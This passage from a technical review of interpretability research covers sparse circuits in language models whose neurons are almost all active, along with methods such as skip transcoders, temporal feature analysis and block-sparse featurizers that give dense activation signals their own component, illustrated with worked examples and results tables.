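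A more direct test for a hidden reasoning signal would be to train separate classifiers on the original activations, the reconstructions and the errors, using texts without verbal cues. If the classifier trained on the errors did well and needed many directions, the signal could plausibly be spread thinly across them. Researchers would still have to check whether those directions are active on most tokens.

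## Sparse circuits in densely active networks

Firing frequencies and reconstruction errors describe what a network's activations contain, but not which parts of them the output depends on. Nearly every part of a network could be active on every token even if each prediction needed only a few parts. The best evidence for sparsity is about how few parts a prediction causally depends on, rather than how few are active.

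To study causal use, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components, such as neurons or attention heads, that causally account for a particular behaviour. Removing each component in turn would take too long in a large model, so researchers usually rank components by attribution, an estimate of each one's effect on the output, and keep the highest-ranked ones.

### Active on every token, needed on few

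Suppose a unit $u$ has the value 2 on every token, while another unit $v$ has the value 4 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. A later neuron combines them into the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(u + v - 5).$$

| Tokens | $v$ | $y$ | $y$ with $u$ set to zero | $y$ with $u$ set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The density of $u$ is 100%, but $u$ affects the output on only 1% of tokens. On the other 99%, the neuron stays below its threshold with or without $u$.

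The result also depends on how we remove the unit. Setting $u$ to zero sometimes changes the output. Setting it to its mean (mean ablation) has no effect, because $u$ always equals its mean. Mean ablation tests only whether the variation in a unit matters.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for circuits among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It expands the activation vector into 14,336 neurons and then compresses the result, so the model's 32 layers have about 459,000 neurons. Practically all of them are active on every token because their activation function almost never outputs exactly zero.

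The tasks test whether the model matches a verb to its subject. After "The parents", for example, it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder versions put other words between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence has a counterfactual partner in which the subject's number changes, so "The parents" becomes "The parent". Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs per task to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured the model's preference, $m$, as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form.

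They first estimated attributions with integrated gradients. If a neuron has the value $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on its partner, its attribution is

$$(v - v') \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial m}{\partial v} \text{ between } v' \text{ and } v.$$

They approximated the average with ten steps. They then tried a faster method called RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear operations at their current values and needs only one gradient calculation. They used the frozen model only to rank the neurons and ran all tests on the original model.

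To test a circuit $C$, they kept its neurons and set all others to their mean over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that survives:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its mean. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 logits, $\varnothing$ has no preference and the circuit alone gives 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, so the ideal value is 0.

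With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, a tiny share of the candidates, especially since a neuron counts separately at each token position. Circuits of SAE latents had to be about as large, even though they could include an entire reconstruction error as one unit. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion.

The choice of units greatly affected circuit size. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output after compression, which, with integrated gradients, required circuits about 100 times as large. The computation is the same in both cases, so a circuit's size partly depends on the coordinates researchers use to describe it.

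### How much circuits vary between examples

A circuit found on sentences built from one template may not describe a broader task, because those sentences are very similar. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, including addition and science questions, on five models. Each circuit contained the top 10% of neurons. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

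Ablating this small common core still reduced accuracy on its own task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating the cores of other tasks did. SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. The results fit the idea that a network uses different neurons for different inputs, but they don't show how many it needs, because Li and Subramani chose the 10% themselves. Noise in the attributions probably also accounts for some of the variation. For the same task, the core they found with RelP and the one they found with a form of integrated gradients shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

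### What a contrast cancels

Contrasting two inputs removes any signal they share. In the example with $u$ and $v$, let $v$ be 4 on the original input and 0 on its partner. As $v$ rises from 0 to 4, the gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the range and 1 for the last quarter, so the attribution of $v$ is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. The attribution of $u$ is zero because $u$ equals 2 on both inputs, even though the output would fall to zero without it. If we instead compare $u$ with a baseline of zero, its attribution is also 1.

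The scoring in the main agreement experiments also cancels shared signals. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the dataset, even in the empty circuit $\varnothing$. For example, a position signal varies a lot in ordinary text, but each template puts the subject and the other words in nearly the same places, so the signal at each place hardly changes and survives the ablation. The preference $m$ subtracts one verb's logit from the other's, which removes anything that raises both equally.

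The 200 neurons therefore account for how the model distinguishes singular from plural, given what the sentences have in common. That is the right target for a study of agreement, but it provides little evidence about dense signals. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so a dense signal carried by the embeddings or the attention layers would not add to their size.

Arora and colleagues also computed attributions against a baseline of zero, without counterfactual partners. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs did, even when they set the ablated neurons to zero instead of their means. These tests removed only part of the contrast, because they still used the difference between two logits.

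Always-active neurons did appear in a case study that used neither kind of subtraction. The study used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and attributed the sum of the five highest logits across individual neurons. The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. Some neurons had a clear role. For most of the 50 questions in the dataset, steering a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

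Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand, each from a different layer, because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They reasoned that always-active neurons provide no useful information about a specific task. Li and Subramani found almost no neurons common to all of their tasks, but their attributions used the difference between a clean and a corrupted input, so neurons like these 12 would rarely have ranked highly.

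It is still unclear whether the 12 neurons matter for the model's predictions. Adding the same number to every logit changes the sum of the top five logits but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that did only this would get a high attribution without affecting the prediction. Ablating the 12 neurons on ordinary text and measuring the change in the probabilities would settle this. Comparing the results of setting their activations to zero and to their means would also show whether the model needs their variation or only their average.

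### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for sparse use in the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where part $c$ reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

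A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when each part is multiplied by any factor between its $g$ and 1. A part must therefore stay intact when $g = 1$ but can be weakened or removed when $g = 0$. Training uses both random factors and adversarial ones, which are chosen to change the output as much as possible. This prevents the method from creating a special part for each input, because the parts for other inputs would disrupt the output whenever the factors switched them on.

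This method assumes only that each input needs few of the parts, whereas an SAE assumes that the activations are sums of rarely active features. However, the method does discourage frequently needed parts, through an extra penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a part is important. This is much like the frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues added to SAEs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its 24 weight matrices, not counting the embeddings, yielded 9,972 parts that were in use. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) were important at each token. The loss shows how well they reproduce the model:

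| Weights used | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
| Less important parts weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 |

The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the important parts alone are a fairly rough approximation. The decomposition is also vulnerable to adversarial search. After 20 steps of searching for harmful factors, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore have a large effect on the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but that much more robustness than this should be achievable.

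A part of a trained network can be active without affecting the output. For example, one part of an attention layer's queries is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier, as in "there is". A token's query can direct attention only to earlier tokens with matching keys. Without a matching key, the query part has no effect on the output, just as $u$ has no effect without $v$.

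### Parts that almost every token needs

Other parts are important nearly all the time. In the model's second layer, one query part is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key part on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, and removing the query part greatly reduced this attention in every head that showed it. An average of 18.9 parts are important per token in this layer, so these two account for about a tenth of the total. They remained this frequent despite the frequency penalty.

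A circuit can seem to work even when it leaves out parts that matter. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raise this to 0.895 when all others are off. But when an adversary chose how strongly to switch the others back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the search for a circuit included an adversary, it found one with 150 parts, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same attack.

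The larger circuit includes a key part that is important on almost every token and helps "lost" attend to "princess". The six-part circuit has no query or key parts, so its attention is presumably spread evenly over the prompt. In a three-token prompt, "princess" still gets about a third of the attention, but in a 500-token text it would get only 0.2%. The short prompt may therefore have hidden the need for a part that the model uses on nearly every token.

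A part can be needed on every token without carrying a dense signal. If the two frequent parts in the second layer produced the same query and key on every token, they would work like a fixed bias instead of a varying signal. The model could still attend more to recent tokens, because its position encoding makes the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between their tokens.

An attention-output part in the last layer raises the same question. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, removing all the other attention-output parts of that layer's circuit lowered the probability of the closing bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing this part too essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues call it a "bias" and suspect that it sets the typical size of the activations. Causal importance can't show whether the part's contribution varies in a way that matters,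 because the method weakens parts towards zero and never replaces their output with its average.

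## Models with a separate dense component

An SAE can represent a dense signal with frequently active latents, split it across many rarer latents, or leave it in the reconstruction error. Several other methods give such signals their own component, or at least penalize them less within the sparse code. The hard part is deciding what belongs in that component, a problem statisticians studied before researchers trained SAEs on language models.

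### Low-rank plus sparse matrices

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start from a matrix $M$ that is the sum of a low-rank matrix $L$ and a sparse matrix $S$. The rows of $L$ all lie in a few shared directions, and most entries of $S$ are zero. To recover both parts from $M$ alone, they solve

$$\min_{L,\,S}\; \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = M.$$

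The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values and stands in for the rank. The sum of absolute entries, $\|S\|_1$, stands in for the number of non-zero entries. For an $n \times n$ matrix, *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) gives $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$.

In the following example, rows are tokens and columns are neurons. A dense signal alternates between +1 and −1, and a rare signal adds 4 to one neuron on one token:

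$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1&1&1\\-1&-1&-1&-1\\1&1&1&1\\-1&-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\-1&-1&-1&-1\\1&1&1&1\\-1&-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this split has the lowest cost of all:

| Split | $\|L\|_*$ | $\lambda\|S\|_1$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in $L$ | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Everything in $S$ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
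| The split shown | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The method can't work for every matrix. A matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank one and is also sparse, so it could belong to either part. The proofs therefore assume that $L$ is spread over many rows and columns (incoherence) and that the non-zero entries of $S$ are at random positions. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (2012) notes that recovery can then succeed even when the rank is almost proportional to the matrix's dimension and a fixed share of the entries of $S$ are non-zero.

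Robust PCA applied directly to activations would require sparsity across neurons, which fails under superposition. The sparse part would instead have to be $ZD$, a sparse code times a dictionary, and robust PCA's guarantees don't automatically extend to that case. Low rank also differs from density. The low-rank part $L$ could absorb thousands of rare features that share 20 dimensions, while a dense signal spread thinly over 400 directions would incur a large rank penalty if placed in $L$.

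### A linear path beside the sparse latents

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, gave transcoders for single MLP layers a linear map that bypasses the sparse latents:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

TopK limits the number of active latents, but $W_{\text{skip}}$ is unconstrained. It was added because a transcoder with only 32 active latents behaves locally like a linear map of rank at most 32, whereas the MLP's local map has a much higher rank.

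The cleanest comparison is on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active per token:

| | SAE on the MLP's output | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Fuzzing score | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Increase in the language model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

Detection and fuzzing are automated interpretability scores. Detection tests whether an explanation identifies the right texts, and fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right tokens. Most of the gain in interpretability comes from using a transcoder instead of an SAE. The linear map adds only one or two points, but it reduces the loss added to the model by about 40%. With 64 active latents, the reduction is 60%, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the plain transcoder inexplicably did worse with this larger budget.

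Paulo and colleagues also trained skip transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where the skip transcoders again beat SAEs on both measures. They didn't train plain transcoders on these models, so the results don't show how much the linear map contributed.

The density plots for Pythia show little evidence that the linear map replaces dense latents. Transcoders had fewer high-density latents than SAEs, but their densities looked much the same with and without the map. The remaining dense latents may compute something nonlinear. The linear map may also mostly carry signals that never had dense latents, such as thinly spread ones.

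For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without the linear map on every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Their plots show lower reconstruction error with the map at the same L0, for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. They also traced which latents affected one prediction on one prompt, and fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence with the map. This is partly because some of the influence passes through the map instead of through latents. L0 counts only active latents, so it also leaves out the map, which acts on every token.

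### Separating what earlier tokens predict

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) separates signals by whether the context predicts them. An SAE treats each token independently, but language model activations depend heavily on earlier tokens. The span of the activation vectors from 500 earlier tokens in the same text accounted for up to 80% of the variance in later activations. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for about 22%.

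Their method, temporal feature analysis, writes the activation vector at token $t$ as

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}, \qquad z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top(x_t - D z_{p,t})\big).$$

An attention layer builds the predictable code $z_p$ from the codes of earlier tokens. The novel code $z_n$ describes the remainder, and $\sigma$, which is TopK or BatchTopK, makes it sparse. The predictable code has no such limit and may use any number of dictionary entries. In practice, the predictable part had low-rank structure, and restricting the size of the attention layer hardly affected reconstruction.

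The term "predictable" is slightly too strong here, because the current token supplies the attention layer's query and so helps determine which earlier tokens the prediction uses.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, while an attention layer trained alone explained 40%. In the full model, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself. The novel part explained 66% by itself, yet its squared error was about four times the activations' squared length. Because this error is so large but varies so little, it is probably mostly constant. The published equations have no decoder bias, so the predictable part may mostly supply the average activation vector, which would be little evidence about dense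 features.

The constant offset can't explain the results on stories, because the mean was subtracted from those codes. In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. Novel codes and SAE codes showed little of this structure. In text more generally, the predictable code resembled the slowly changing half of the activations (a similarity of 0.75, against 0.18 for the fast half). The novel code showed the reverse pattern, and SAE codes were also closer to the fast half.

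Smoothing could produce some of this. Neighbouring averages over the previous 20 tokens share 19 tokens, so they would have a correlation of 0.95 even if the tokens were independent. A running average of SAE codes would therefore be a fairer baseline than SAE codes for single tokens. Smoothing could also help explain why the predictable code followed a much smoother path than the other codes in chat conversations, although the predictable code also separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

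The results of a test on invented relationships are harder to explain by smoothing. Gemma read a random walk over a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, so it could learn which words were neighbours only from the context. The predictable code reproduced the layout of the graph, while the SAE codes did so only partly. Replacing the current node's predictable code with another node's changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for only four of nine nodes, but none of the other codes allowed such edits.

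The main limitation here is that predictability and density are different properties. Suppose 1% of documents are in French and a feature marks every token in them. The feature is entirely predictable after the first few words, yet its density is only 1%. Conversely, the latents for meaningful words in Gemma's early layers are active on a large share of tokens but depend on the current word, so much of their signal would go into the sparse code.

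### Sparse blocks with dense codes inside

Some features need several coordinates whenever they are present. The months of the year, for example, can form a circle in activation space. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time to represent a point on a circle, it needs 32 latents to keep the error below 10% of the radius, and 315 to keep it below 1%. A block of two directions represents every point exactly.

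Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise this calculation. For a feature with $d_i$ dimensions and length $t$, an SAE that can use only $k < d_i$ latents for it needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i-k)/k}$$

latents to keep the error below $\varepsilon$, for some constant $C$. Their alternative, SASA, divides the latents into groups and keeps the $s$ groups whose activations have the greatest length. Within an active group, all the coordinates can be non-zero at no further cost. A nuclear-norm penalty on each group's encoder and decoder, similar to the one on $L$ in robust PCA, discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

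On GPT-2, they compared 20 active groups of six with SAEs that had 120 active latents:

| | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered language-model performance | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Failures of general latents, by concept family | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The second row measures the extent to which narrower latents replace a general one, for example when a latent for "Tuesday" replaces the latent for weekdays. The third row tests whether the units that detect a family also reveal which member is present. SASA did better on both measures, but lost about four times as much of the language model's performance. However, its reconstruction has less freedom, since choosing 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 180 bits, compared with about 1,090 for choosing 120 of 24,576 separate latents.

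The lower interpretability score may be partly due to the scoring method, which requires one description of a whole group. One GPT-2 group covers days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of the group's space. In Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of a month group from the activations cut the probability of month names from 86% to 41%, so the group affected the output.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to vision models. It describes three block-sparse featurizers, which differ in how they select the active blocks and whether the directions within a block must be perpendicular. All three assume that an activation vector is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, much as in the Minkowski representation hypothesis, but the shapes need not be convex. On artificial data, they reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of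 individual features, compared with about 53% for an SAE. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the featurizers described activations more compactly than SAEs did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions.

An independent test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) was less favourable. On the paper's own artificial data, the block-sparse featurizer recovered 77% of features well, against 36% for a plain SAE and 65% for an SAE with its latents grouped after training. Some features still split across two blocks, and raising the number of active blocks from four to eight made every feature split. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered features to 90%. Blocks of different sizes, which would suit real features better, failed to train properly.

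Researchers also disagree about whether splitting requires blocks. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that general features which disappear as an ordinary SAE grows should return once it is large enough. They found instances of this in two text-embedding models, using SAEs with up to 131,072 latents. This weakens the case for using blocks to recover lost general features, but a latent for "month" still wouldn't encode a month's position on the circle of months.

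### A block that is always on

Blocks allow a dense code inside a feature, but the model still allows only a few features to be active at a time. A block that is active on every token always counts toward that limit. If the roughly 105 dense latents in Gemma's last layer span about 50 dimensions, they would fill nine six-dimensional blocks, almost half of a limit of 20 active blocks per token. But blocks represent both signs of a signal with one coordinate, so they don't need antipodal pairs.

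The derivation in *Structuring Sparsity* shows why a uniform penalty doesn't suit permanent signals. If a block is active with probability $\pi$ and its code is then spread evenly over a ball of volume $V$, the best penalty for using it is

$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues use the same $\pi$ for all blocks. Giving each block its own $\pi$ leads to very different penalties. With $\sigma = 1$ and $V = 100$, the penalty is 9.2 for a block that is active 1% of the time, 4.6 at 50% and only 0.01 at 99%. An almost permanent block should therefore be nearly free, which is the opposite of what a frequency penalty does. In practice, one could exempt a few blocks from the selection rule. A good first test would be artificial data with one permanent feature, since in Jerpelea and Ananthram's data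 each feature is active in about 3% of samples.

### Comparing the methods

No study has tested all these methods on the same activations, so comparisons of reconstruction rest on each method's own baseline:

| Method | Dense structure it can hold | Reconstruction at a similar sparsity setting | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip transcoder | Any linear function of the layer's input | Better than a plain transcoder | Slightly higher scores than a plain transcoder |
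| Temporal feature analysis | Whatever attention can build from earlier tokens | About equal to SAEs | Readable novel latents, but no scores |
| SASA | Several coordinates within each active group | Slightly worse than SAEs | Lower scores, but better at identifying family members |
| Block-sparse featurizers | Several coordinates within each active block | Fewer bits for the same quality in DINOv3 | Visible shapes such as lighting and curves |

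Of these models, only skip transcoders and temporal feature analysis can represent a dense signal without using up places in the sparse code. "Similar sparsity" is also least informative for these two, because the sparsity count excludes the dense component.

### Can the dense part absorb too much?

An unrestricted dense part may absorb structure that the sparse latents should explain. In an SAE, a linear map from the activations to themselves could copy them perfectly and leave nothing for the latents to do. A skip transcoder avoids this extreme because its input and output differ. But Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns the transcoder into a model of the residual stream after the layer. If the MLP's output is perpendicular to its input and a tenth as long, the identity matrix alone then reproduces 99% of the residual stream's squared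 length without explaining anything the MLP does.

Even the ordinary version can absorb rare features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise, and a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. The neuron outputs 0.5 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so the linear function $x/2$ matches it exactly. The linear map can therefore reproduce the neuron's output without a latent for the feature, although a latent would have been easy to interpret.

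Superposition makes this less likely. If other features add noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the reading, the share of the output's variance that a linear map can explain along this direction is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+\sigma^2},$$

where $p$ is the feature's density. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about what 100 active features produce in Gemma 2 2B, the share is 20% at a density of 1% and 86% at a density of 50%. A linear map therefore favours dense features even without a rule that tells it to. The advantage disappears for rare features in directions with little noise.

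Interpretability scores don't measure how much the dense part has absorbed, because they cover only the sparse latents. If the dense part absorbed a set of interpretable features, the average score of the remaining latents might not change. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of the linear map to future work, but suggested examining its singular vectors and comparing the map with the best linear approximation of the MLP. One could also split the map into simpler parts, as parameter decomposition does with a network's own weights.

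In temporal feature analysis, the balance between the predictable and novel parts can depend on training. The novel part dominated early on, before the predictable part took over. In some runs, often on Llama, the novel part later took over again and made the predictable part useless. Switching the activation function from TopK to BatchTopK stabilised training on Llama. If the choice of activation function can determine which part represents a signal, the final split is weak evidence about how the network organises that signal. Lubana and colleagues suggest training the predictable part to reconstruct the activations by itself and the novel part to reconstruct only the remainder. This would stop the two parts from competing, but the predictable part would then account for as much of the activations as it could.

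The objection doesn't make a sparse-only model better, though. An ordinary SAE also leaves part of the activations unexplained, as reconstruction error, and forcing a dense signal into dozens of latents that nobody can interpret doesn't explain it either. A linear map is at least a fixed object that researchers can inspect.

A sensible compromise is to limit the dense part, raising the rank of $W_{\text{skip}}$ from zero in small steps and recording the reconstruction error and the latents that disappear at each step. If the first few dozen dimensions replaced frequent latents and left the rare ones intact, the dense part would be working as intended. Researchers should run the same procedure on artificial data that contain only rare features, where any improvement from the linear map would come from absorbing those features.
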